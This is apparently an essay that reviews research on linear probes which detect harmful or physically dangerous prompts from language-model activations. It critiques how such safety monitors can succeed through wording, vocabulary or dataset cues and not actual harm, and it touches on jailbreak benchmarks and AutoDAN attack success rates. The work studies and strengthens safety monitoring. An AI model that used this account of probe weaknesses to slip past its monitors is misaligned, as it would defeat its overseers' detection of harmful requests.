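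Some of that may be due to vocabulary. The August revision adds a classifier that uses no activations, only word counts weighted so that rare words matter more (TF-IDF). It classifies 79.8% of the tasks correctly and detects 70.1% of the physical dangers. The combined probe for Qwen2.5-3B classifies 86.2% of the tasks correctly and detects 81.3% of the physical dangers. This is an improvement over word counts, but a much smaller one than one would expect if the wording gave no sign of physical danger. The physical tasks lack the 25 keywords but evidently contain other words that indicate danger. Such lexical shortcuts are also common in collections of harmful requests.

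The word counts allow an easy check on the transfer result. If a word-count classifier trained on physical danger also detected most of the content danger, shared vocabulary could explain the physical probe's success. If it failed where the probe succeeded, the case for a shared direction would be much stronger. The benchmark allows another check, because Yin and colleagues also wrote 100 hazards in four wordings each. For one hazard, the wordings range from "Causing harm to property" through "Causing an explosion hazard" to placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on. A content probe that detected the first wording but missed the last would be responding to the wording rather than the hazard, which is the same in both.

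### From paired templates to balanced objects and places

The paper's two versions differ most in how they test for physical danger without verbal cues. For the first version, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of household instructions, each with one safe and one risky instruction, and avoided words that directly refer to harm. The pairs covered ten types of risk, such as metal in a microwave or liquid near a powered device. They kept each pair together in either the training or the test data. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an accuracy of 99.6% and an AUROC that rounded to 1.000.

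The revision drops this result and describes these paired templates as prone to shortcuts. Keeping each pair together prevents a probe from memorising that pair, but other pairs in the family can follow the same pattern. If the risky instruction usually names a metal object and the safe one a ceramic object, a probe can succeed by detecting metal objects, even with no information about microwaves.

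For the revision they built a pool of 10,000 instructions to put an object in a place, in which the danger depends on the combination. A simple example shows the idea:

| | In the microwave | On a lit burner |
|---|---|---|
| Metal pan | unsafe | safe |
| Paper plate | safe | unsafe |

Each object and each place occurs once in a safe instruction and once in an unsafe one, so neither "pan" nor "microwave" predicts the label, and a linear classifier that adds up a contribution from each word can do no better than chance. The real pool has 650 combinations of object and place and is only approximately balanced, but the word-count classifier still performs at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.497. A probe on the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined the words, has an AUROC of 0.500.

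At layer 25 of Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.905 under ordinary cross-validation. That figure is inflated because instructions with the same object and place appear in both the training and test data. The probe can memorise that a metal pan in the microwave is unsafe and recognise the combination in another sentence. When Wang and colleagues tested the probe only on combinations absent from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.718.

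They then ran the same test with labels that have the same balanced structure but no basis in physics, so knowledge of the world could not help. The AUROC was 0.398, below the chance level of 0.5, because balanced labels mislead the probe when some combinations are held out. If the metal pan in the microwave is held out of the four combinations above, the pan and the microwave each appear only in a safe instruction among the remaining three. A probe that scores each word by its training labels will therefore wrongly classify the held-out combination as safe. The same happens with any of the four, so the AUROC in this tiny example would be 0. In a pool of 650 combinations, holding some out shifts the balance much less, but the shift still tends to favour the wrong answer.

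The score of 0.718 is better than it looks, because a probe with no physical information would score about 0.4 in this test. The activations of Qwen2.5-3B seem to contain information about which objects are dangerous in which places, and this extends to combinations the probe wasn't trained on.

It is less clear how general that information is. Every object and place can still appear in the training data in other combinations. If the probe was trained on a metal spoon in the microwave labelled unsafe, it may correctly classify a metal fork there as unsafe only because the model represents forks and spoons similarly. The control doesn't rule this out, because its labels don't depend on physics, so similar objects needn't have similar labels. A harder test would hold out a whole mechanism of danger, for instance by training on fires and spills and testing on metal in microwaves.

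The choice of layer 25 adds a smaller uncertainty. Wang and colleagues picked it by comparing layers on the same pool under ordinary cross-validation, then used it for the test with held-out combinations. The instructions used to compute the final score had therefore already influenced the choice of layer, which can make the score slightly too high. The score could also be too low, because ordinary cross-validation favours layers where combinations are easy to memorise, and another layer might do better on new ones. Choosing the layer again within each round of training, using only the training combinations, would remove the problem.

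On a fixed set of 2,000 instructions from the pool, the probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe instructions) of 0.671. Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to judge the same instructions in words, and the models scored between 0.538 and 0.577. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same pool, while the models were given none. Still, the result fits the idea that a model's activations can contain information about physical danger that its answers don't reliably express.

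The balanced pool covers only physical danger, so its results don't show whether physical and content danger share a direction, but it would be a good test set for that question. Single words in the pool wouldn't help a probe trained on requests for poison or instructions to ignite curtains, so an AUROC clearly above chance would be much stronger evidence of a shared direction than any result from the 600 household tasks.

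## Categories of harmful request

People ask language models for help with weapons, fraud, hate campaigns and breaches of privacy, and developers generally want models to refuse. The danger is explicit in the wording of these requests, so a shared direction seems more likely here than for household hazards such as curtains and microwaved eggs. Some researchers report a single direction for harmful requests, some report a group of related directions, and others find no part of activation space that is specific to harm. These claims conflict less than they appear to because they are based on different measurements.

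### Fifty-five probes and ten safe prompts

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 categories of harmful question, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each category had ten questions, and all 55 probes used the same ten safe examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The probes used the output of the attention step before the model adds it to the residual stream, which gave better results than the residual stream on nearly every measure.

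On held-out data the probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 and a mean AUROC of about 0.97, with little difference between categories. But twenty prompts is a tiny sample for a probe with 4,096 weights. To get more examples, Shah and colleagues trained on the activation at every token, so even "how" and "the" are labelled harmful when they occur in a harmful question. They kept a tenth of the data for testing but don't state whether they split it by prompt or by token. A split by prompt would leave only one harmful and one safe prompt in each test set. If they split by token instead, tokens from the same prompt would be in both the training and the test data, and a probe could score well by picking up features specific to each prompt.

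The probes' mean accuracy fell to 0.65 on prompts from other sources, which were 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Guessing would give 0.5. Most of the errors were harmful requests that the probes classified as safe, especially in the earliest and latest layers. In a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the probes missed even more harmful requests.

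This OOD test doesn't show whether a weapons probe can detect fraud, because Shah and colleagues pooled all 55 probes into one classifier. Its score for a prompt x is the highest score from any of them:

f(x) = max(p₁(x), p₂(x), …, p₅₅(x))

The pool can catch a HarmBench request about explosives if only the weapons probe responds, so high accuracy would be possible even if the 55 directions were unrelated. The low accuracy is more informative, because a miss means that none of the 55 probes responded. If the pool classified 90% of the mathematics problems correctly, an overall accuracy of 0.65 would mean that it caught only 40% of the harmful requests. The probes apparently learned a good deal that was specific to their own dataset. A 55-by-55 transfer table would have answered the question about categories directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

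### What an effective rank of one means

Shah and colleagues instead looked for a common direction in the probe weights. They made the 55 weight vectors the columns of a matrix and applied a singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD first finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, called their energy. Each later direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining energy as possible, until none is left. Each direction has a singular value σ, whose square is the energy along it.

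The effective rank K is the number of directions needed to capture a chosen fraction τ of the energy:

K = the smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

For 55 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the first component would hold only about 2% of the energy. With τ set to 0.95, Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, and concluded that the harmful categories form a subspace with a single dominant direction. Qwen2 gave similar results, but only at lower values of τ.

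It helps to translate this into angles. If the 55 weight vectors have the same length and every pair has the same cosine c, the first component holds the fraction

(1 + 54c) / 55

of the energy. This reaches 95% when c is about 0.95, so the probes would be only 18 degrees apart. Such close agreement is surprising for probes trained on ten harmful prompts each. In the household tasks, two probes for random groups of the same hazards were 60 degrees apart, and each of them had more than 400 tasks to learn from.

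### How a shared safe set lines the directions up

Part of the agreement comes from the safe prompts. The first section showed that sampling error in a shared safe average makes two directions look more alike, and with only ten safe prompts that error is large. A shared safe set can also align the directions without any sampling error.

Let s be the mean activation of the safe prompts, c the common centre of the harmful categories, and c + eᵢ the mean of category i. The mean-difference direction for category i is then

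dᵢ = (c − s) + eᵢ

The term c − s appears in every one of the 55 directions. Suppose it has length 3, and each category's own offset eᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to c − s and to all the other offsets. For any two categories,

dᵢ · dⱼ = 3² = 9

‖dᵢ‖² = 3² + 1² = 10

cos θ = 9/10 = 0.9

The directions are 26 degrees apart, although the categories' own offsets are all at right angles to each other. The table shows how the result depends on the distance between the safe mean and the common centre. The last column gives the AUROC of one category's probe on another category when both use the same safe prompts, assuming that activations vary by one unit in every direction, as in the earlier worked example.

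| Distance from safe mean to common centre | Cosine between two categories | Angle | Energy in first of 55 components | AUROC on another category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 2% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60° | 51% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 37° | 80% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 26° | 90% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 16° | 96% | 0.9997 |

Shah and colleagues used fitted probes rather than mean differences, but the same argument applies because the covariance-corrected probe S⁻¹dᵢ contains the term S⁻¹(c − s) for every category. The argument also explains why the household probes agreed much less, even though they too shared their safe tasks. The safe household tasks resembled the hazardous ones, so the two groups were probably close together, whereas Alpaca instructions differ from harmful questions in many ways.

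As before, the geometry can't show whether c − s represents harmfulness or a confound such as wording, which the next section examines. As the last column of the table shows, a direct transfer test that reused the same safe prompts wouldn't settle this either.

Subtracting the average of the 55 directions before the SVD would at least show what the categories have in common beyond their distance from Alpaca. In the example with a distance of 5, the subtraction raises the effective rank at the 95% threshold from 1 to 52, because only the perpendicular offsets remain. Shah and colleagues applied the SVD without subtracting the average, so their effective rank can't be used to tell a common notion of harm from a common difference between two datasets.

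A better remedy is to give each category its own safe prompts on the same topic and from the same source. These might be questions about the history of firearms for the weapons probe and about lawful deductions for the tax fraud probe. The harmful and safe prompts in each category would then differ little in source or topic. If the directions still pointed the same way, harmfulness would be a much more plausible reason.

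### Probing again after ablation

One result from Shah and colleagues seems to be evidence against a single direction. For each category and layer, they ablated the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 and the mean AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. In Qwen2 the accuracy stayed at 0.89, although the mean AUROC fell from 0.98 to about 0.9. If each category differed from the safe prompts only along its probe's direction, the new probes should have done no better than chance. Shah and colleagues suggest each category may have a more complex, nonlinear representation.

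A much simpler representation could produce the same result, because a probe's weights generally don't point along the difference between the class means. In the earlier example with uneven spread, danger A had mean (16, 1) and its best probe had weights (1, 1). Ablating (1, 1) leaves the perpendicular direction (1, −1), along which A still lies 3.64 standard deviations from the safe examples. The AUROC therefore falls only from 0.998 to 0.995, even though the two classes differ by a single vector.

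Ablating the difference in means would be a stricter test, because it gives the two classes the same average activation and therefore the same average score along every direction. If a new linear probe still worked well on fresh prompts, its success would be hard to explain by a single difference in means.

The second set of probes also shares a direction. Its first component holds at least 84% of the energy in every layer. For vectors of equal length, 84% corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees between them. A large difference between Alpaca and the harmful questions would explain this too, since ablating one direction would leave much of that difference for all 55 new probes to detect.

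The parts of the weight vectors specific to each category show little sign of reflecting its subject. Shah and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity and compared the groups with the broader categories in the dataset. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. A component common to all the vectors can't affect this comparison, because the grouping depends only on the differences between them. With ten prompts per category, those differences may be mostly noise.

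The probes' highest-scoring words raise further doubt about the common component. On 300 passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, the top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". Nine of the ten were also in the top ten for the data theft probe at layer 19. A direction that represented harm should respond more to "terrorism" than to "Halifax", but the weapons probe scored "Halifax" higher.

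Interventions on the model don't resolve this. Llama gave safe responses to 89% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another benchmark. Ablating the dominant direction raised this to 91%, and so did ablating all 55 directions. If the model relied on the dominant direction to recognise harmful requests, ablating it should have made the responses less safe. Steering with that direction, however, raised safe responses to 100% at the best setting and cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a method that evolves attack prompts automatically, from 94% to 50%. AutoDAN succeeded every time against Qwen2, with or without steering. Shah and colleagues don't compare these results with steering along a random direction at the same strength, so some of the effect in Llama could come simply from disturbing the model.

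### Category directions in an untrained network

Maruyama and Pace made a larger and more careful comparison of categories in a 2026 research report on the forum LessWrong. They followed seven categories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers released copies saved at many stages. The categories were discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they used 1,000 training prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, and up to 150 test prompts. The safe prompts again came from Alpaca. They computed mean-difference directions at layer 15 in 39 saved copies of the model, from random initialisation to the finished assistant.

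At initialisation, when the weights were random and the model had learned nothing about harm or language, the directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 on test prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC stayed high and nearly identical across all seven categories throughout training.

An untrained network can do this because it assigns a different random vector to each token. Attention mixes the vectors of a prompt's tokens, so the activation at a later token depends on the earlier words. A mean-difference direction then works much like a word count, giving high scores to words that are more common in the harmful prompts than in Alpaca. The random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so different words barely interfere with each other.

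Maruyama and Pace checked this by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. For some categories, the AUROC of the early directions fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation, so the rewritten prompts must still have contained some cue that can be detected without understanding their meaning. Directions from the finished model also did well on the rewritten prompts, as expected if training had added information about meaning.

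Their out-of-distribution (OOD) tests used harmful requests from other benchmarks. On one of these, MaliciousInstruct, some early checkpoints still gave a surprisingly high AUROC. The most informative test paired harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with safe versions that kept the structure of each request but replaced the harmful content. For example, a request for instructions to build a bomb might become a request for instructions to build a shed. On this test, the directions were near chance at initialisation and improved fairly steadily with training. The AUROC at initialisation was roughly 0.5 to 0.7 in an earlier version of the report by Maruyama and Pace. The high early scores returned when the safe prompts were also paraphrased to give them a different sentence structure from the harmful ones.

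The gradual improvement on the cleaned pairs is better evidence of learned harmfulness than any result from the probes for the 55 categories. It also comes closer to testing whether a direction works across categories, because each direction was tested on the same general collection of harmful requests. But AdvBench and HarmBench mix many kinds of harm, and a direction could do fairly well by detecting only requests that resemble its own category. The results would need to be broken down by type of request to show whether, for instance, the privacy direction detects requests about bomb-making.

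Two control experiments help to explain the high scores at initialisation. In one, Maruyama and Pace computed a direction that separates true from false sentences about cities. Its AUROC started well below its maximum and rose during training, so mean-difference directions don't always separate two classes well in an untrained network. The harmful and safe datasets evidently contain cues that the true and false sentences lack.

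In the other, they assigned the labels "safe" and "harmful" at random 20 times before computing the direction. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, but individual results varied widely in later copies of the model. A random division usually puts slightly more of the harmful prompts on one side. When the two real groups lie far apart, even this imbalance can tilt the random direction toward or away from the real difference, giving an AUROC well above or below 0.5. A single high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the training labels captured anything.

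### Related directions that stay distinct

Maruyama and Pace also measured the cosines between the seven directions. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination lie further out, and privacy is the clearest outlier. The order is similar when they compare each category with a general harm direction computed from all seven. Violence and non-violent crime have the highest cosines with it, and privacy has the lowest.

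The directions never merge into one. Most of the change in their arrangement happens between initialisation and step 100,000, after which the pattern stays fairly stable. The main later change comes during supervised fine-tuning, when the developers train the model on example conversations. The directions for privacy and hate speech then move somewhat closer to the one for general harm. Maruyama and Pace conclude that the model represents a component common to all harm, along with persistent differences between categories.

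The shared safe set makes the common component hard to measure here as well, because all seven directions start from the Alpaca average. The comparison with general harm is also biased because the general direction is computed from the same seven categories. Even if the seven directions were equally long and mutually perpendicular, each would have a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with their average. A positive cosine with general harm is therefore not evidence of a shared representation, though the differences between categories may still be informative.

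The cluster and the outlier are already visible at initialisation, when they can only reflect the prompts. Questions about drugs, fraud and violence may simply share words and sentence forms that questions about privacy don't. Training could later make the same arrangement reflect meaning, but its persistence alone doesn't show this. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether privacy stands apart because of the dataset or because of how the model represents it.

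The released data include the average activations for every category and every saved copy of the model, so anyone could subtract the common centre of the seven categories from each and see which similarities remain. Comparing the result with the same calculation at initialisation would give a rough idea of how much of the arrangement the model learned.

Steering provides some evidence that the model uses the later directions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made the finished model incoherent, while those from about step 100,000 onward changed its refusal rate more predictably. However, refusal isn't the same as harmfulness, and the section on recognising harm explains the difference.

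### One direction in each domain

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a single direction between safe and unsafe, and it covers far more kinds of text. The researchers used PolyGuard, a benchmark of more than 100,000 prompts from eight domains: regulation, law, finance, cybersecurity, code, education, human resources and social media. They added 5,000 prompts for detecting prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) and about 250,000 examples from ToxiGen, a dataset that includes subtle and implicit hate speech. In a separate test, they covered 16 languages other than English.

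For each domain, Ermellino and colleagues computed a Fisher discriminant, the covariance-corrected direction from the first section, at every layer. They chose the layer where this direction best separated 50 safe and 50 unsafe validation prompts, then trained a linear probe there on 250 prompts of each kind. They repeated this with four different splits of the data. The eight models were four encoders, which turn text into vectors without generating text, and four generative models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

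The table gives F1 scores for logistic probes on one encoder and one generative model. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags. A perfect score is 1, and a classifier that flags everything scores 0.67 if half the test prompts are unsafe.

| Domain or task | BERT-base (encoder) | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.95 | 0.99 |
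| Law | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Code | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Human resources | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Education | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Regulation | 0.79 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Social media | 0.70 to 0.73 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| Prompt injection | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| ToxiGen | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the other languages, the Llama probes scored between 0.75 for Arabic and 0.84 for German. On the English tests, the probes also did better than several language models designed to detect unsafe text. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 500 examples from the same dataset as the test prompts.

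Linear probes work across a wide range of domains. But every two-class linear classifier uses a single direction, so its success shows only that one direction is enough for that domain. Ermellino and colleagues computed a new direction for each domain and each language, and often used a different layer as well. They defend this choice by arguing that what counts as "safe" or "unsafe" depends on the context. They didn't test the finance direction on cybersecurity or measure the angle between the finance and cybersecurity directions, so their results are equally compatible with one direction for all eight domains and with eight unrelated directions.

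The data would suit a proper transfer test because each domain's safe and unsafe prompts both come from that domain, so the probes don't all rely on one safe set that differs in topic and source. An eight-by-eight table of results for probes trained on one domain and tested on another, all at the same layer, would show whether unsafe financial requests and unsafe code share anything beyond being different from everyday instructions.

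Such a test would still need to check how much of the result comes from vocabulary alone. At layer 0, before attention has combined the words, three of the four encoders separate safe from unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources. Later layers add at most about 0.01, so the identity of the words is nearly enough to separate the prompts in these domains. On ToxiGen, the same three encoders start at 0.73 or 0.74 and rise to between 0.79 and 0.82, so context matters more there.

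ToxiGen is also the clearest case in which a single direction falls short. For Llama-3.2-3B, raising the number of training examples from 250 to 5,000 per class improved the F1 score only from 0.756 to 0.766, so too few examples can't be the main reason for the low score. The model may represent implicit hate in a way that a linear probe can't capture, or the labels may be too ambiguous for any classifier to do much better. Ermellino and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest nonlinear methods for such cases.

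### A causal test that tests only the probe

Ermellino and colleagues also claim that their directions have a causal role in how the model represents safety. They took unsafe prompts that a probe had classified correctly, subtracted a multiple α of the probe's direction from each activation, and ran the same probe on the result. With α below 4, the probe classified nearly all the prompts as safe. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect.

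Simple algebra predicts both results. Let w be the probe's weights and b its constant, so that it flags an activation x when w · x + b is positive. Subtracting α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ changes the score to

w · x + b − α‖w‖

The classification must change once α exceeds (w · x + b)/‖w‖, the distance from the activation to the probe's boundary. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, so subtracting it hardly changes the score. The same would happen with a probe for any property, including one the model never uses. The experiment measures how far the unsafe prompts lie from the boundary, and its outcome doesn't depend on anything the model does afterwards.

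A real steering experiment would let the model continue from the altered activation. It could show whether the model then treats an unsafe request as safe, and whether a direction from one domain has this effect in another.

### No subspace specific to harmful prompts

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Most of their paper concerns changes to a model's weights. They found that the weight directions that safety training changes most amplify the effects of both useful and harmful fine-tuning. They then asked whether harmful prompts occupy their own part of activation space.

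Ponkshe and colleagues gave models from the Llama and Qwen families 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The useful prompts were competition mathematics problems from MATH, and the harmful ones came from BeaverTails and ToxiGen. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token the model generated. For each dataset, they used an SVD to find the smallest set of directions that captured a chosen fraction of the activations' energy.

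Suppose this gives k perpendicular unit vectors for one dataset and l for another. The overlap between the subspaces they span is the sum of the squared cosines between each vector in one set and each vector in the other, divided by the smaller of k and l. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For random subspaces in d dimensions, the expected overlap is the larger of k and l, divided by d.

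In all three pairs of datasets, the subspaces overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, and sometimes overlapped less. The same held for other layers, earlier tokens and a different set of harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues found no evidence of a subspace specific to harmful prompts.

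This is consistent with the success of linear probes, because the overlap depends on the directions in which activations vary most, while a probe can use a direction in which they vary little. Suppose safe activations have mean zero, with a variance of 100 along each of 100 directions and a variance of 1 along one more. Harmful activations have the same spread, but their mean lies 4 units away along that last direction. Capturing 99% of the energy in either set takes the same 100 directions, so the overlap is 1, the maximum. A probe along the remaining direction still separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.998.

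The comparison between the harmful datasets also depends on their form. BeaverTails contains questions to an assistant, while ToxiGen contains statements about groups of people. A harmful question may produce activations more like those for a mathematics problem than those for a toxic statement, because both are requests for an answer. The overlap between the two harmful datasets could therefore be low even if the model represented the harm in both along the same direction.

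Ponkshe and colleagues accept that individual directions can strongly affect a model's refusals, but they dispute that these directions form a stable subspace specific to safety, which developers could edit or protect without affecting the model's other abilities. Their results make it unlikely that harmful prompts share a large region of activation space that contains no harmless prompts. Prompts about weapons, fraud, hate and privacy could still share a single direction if it accounts for only a small part of the variation in the activations.

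## Whether a harmfulness probe reads harm or wording

Many of the high scores for harmful requests come from probes that compare them with prompts from another source, usually Alpaca. Such a probe could succeed by detecting how the requests are worded, even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one in the same words. *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the Wang group that studied household robots), tested this. It concluded that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, and that this is inherent to probing. The experiments support the first conclusion fairly well for the probes they trained. The second doesn't follow, because the experiments varied the models, layers and classifiers but always used training data in which harmful and harmless requests were also worded differently.

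### Accuracy on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues recorded the last-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap, on these activations. Its accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets was above 98% in all seven models. For the transfer test, they trained the probes on safe prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested them on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless ones from Dolly, another collection of instructions.

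Each test dataset contains only one class, so accuracy on HarmBench or AdvBench is a detection rate, and the error rate on Dolly is a false-positive rate. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged as harmful in each dataset.

| Model | Trained on BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
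| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

The probes detect between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests, which is a bad result for a monitor. In 14 of the 28 comparisons, the probe flags a smaller share of the harmful requests than of the harmless Dolly prompts. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix such a probe, since it would also flag more Dolly prompts. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the rates in the table imply AUROCs from about 0.23 to 0.73, excluding the one probe that detected nothing, for which the calculation is impossible. Accuracy on a single class doesn't show whether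 a probe ranks prompts fairly well but has a poor threshold, or ranks them backwards.

A backwards ranking suggests that the probe relies on a cue whose link to the label is reversed in the test data. That cue could be sentence form. Judging by its name, ForbiddenQuestions is a set of questions, while Wang, Wei and colleagues describe Alpaca as an instruction-following dataset. A probe trained on these two might learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as safe. If HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, the probe would classify most of their requests as safe and the questions in Dolly as harmful.

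This is only a hypothesis, because Wang, Wei and colleagues didn't report how many questions and commands each dataset contains, though these would be easy to count. A more direct test would add harmless questions to the safe training prompts, so that sentence form no longer predicted the label. The researchers already had two suitable collections, SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, but used them only for tests within the training distribution. If detection on AdvBench rose sharply after this change, sentence form would explain much of the failure.

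The datasets may also contain different kinds of harm, in which case some of the fall would reflect poor transfer between categories rather than differences in wording. The experiment can't separate the two effects because changing the dataset changes both the wording and the kind of harm.

### Word counts, cleaned prompts and paraphrases

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues first tested a naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to the model. It scores a prompt by how much more often its words and short word sequences occur in harmful prompts than in safe ones. Its accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets was 84 to 100%, and mostly above 95%.

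So a probe's 98% accuracy on such data is no evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. But the comparison doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary either, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different information. Testing which one the probe detects requires prompts that make harmful requests in harmless-sounding words, or harmless requests in harmful-sounding words.

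Wang, Wei and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes in three models on harmful prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, MaliciousInstruct or JailbreakBench, with Alpaca or Dolly as the safe set, and tested the probes on the rewritten prompts.

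The probes' accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8 and 37% on the cleaned prompts. The correct label for a cleaned prompt is "benign", so across all the tests, the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these prompts as harmful after the harm was gone.

They then asked GPT-4o to change the phrasing and sentence structure of the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts while keeping their meaning. Accuracy rose to between 82.7 and 100%. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the probe classified 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts correctly and 96.0% of the paraphrased ones. Since the prompts in both tests are harmless, the increase is good evidence that the original phrasing was raising the scores.

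It is less clear which aspect of the phrasing matters. To clean the prompts, GPT-4o was instructed to replace the dangerous words with ones that resemble them in sound or form, and was given the example of changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some cleaned prompts are therefore in odd English and still resemble the harmful originals. Paraphrasing may fix the odd English as well as change the sentence structure. It also puts the prompt in GPT-4o's style, which might be closer to that of the safe training set. Paraphrasing harmless Dolly prompts and checking whether their scores also fell would give some idea of how much the style contributes.

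The most important control is to paraphrase the harmful originals. The probes should miss these reworded prompts if they rely entirely on phrasing, and miss fewer of them if they also detect harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues paraphrased only the cleaned prompts, so their results can't show whether the probes respond to harm at all.

In their last test, Wang, Wei and colleagues ran the probes on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of them. The researchers attribute this to trigger words like "kill", which is plausible, but the false-positive rate alone doesn't show it. If many of the safe prompts are questions, a probe that treated questions as harmful would flag them whatever words they contained. Testing the probes on questions in the same form but without alarming words would show whether the words are responsible.

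### How a probe can respond to both

A small example shows why these results don't force a choice between harm and wording. Suppose the harmful training prompts differ from the safe ones in two ways. Their wording moves the activation a distance a along one direction, and their harmfulness moves it a distance b along a perpendicular direction. The mean-difference direction points partly along each. A prompt's wording then adds

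a² / √(a² + b²)

to its score, and its harmfulness adds

b² / √(a² + b²)

The ratio of wording's contribution to harmfulness's is the square of a/b, so a moderate difference between the two distances makes a much larger difference in their shares of the score. If a is 3.46 and b is 2, with a variance of one in every direction, wording adds 3 to the score and harmfulness adds 1. Safe training prompts then average 0 and harmful ones average 4, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.

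The table compares this probe with two others that separate the training data equally well, one that responds only to wording and one that responds only to harm. The last column gives the results of Wang, Wei and colleagues.

| Test prompts | Wording only | Harm only | Both | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, original wording | 98% flagged | 98% | 98% | nearly all |
| Harmless, original wording (cleaned) | 98% | 2% | 84% | 63 to 92% |
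| Harmful, new wording | 2% | 98% | 16% | no paraphrase test |
| Harmless, new wording (cleaned and paraphrased) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 17% |

The observed rates rule out a probe that responds only to harm. They fit a probe that responds to both harm and wording somewhat better than one that responds only to wording, because removing the dangerous terms lowered the share of flagged prompts. This drop doesn't prove that the probe responds to harm, though, because the cleaning also removed the trigger words.

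Within either wording, the mixed probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.76, but it would look useless in a test like the one on cleaned prompts, where its accuracy is only 16%. A probe along the harm direction alone would reach an AUROC of 0.92. In this example, the model represents harm quite clearly, but the probe captures it poorly because of its training data.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

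Real probes also combine fair ranking with poor decisions. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation uses much the same technical vocabulary as a request to adapt it for an attack. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz checked and labelled every pair by hand.

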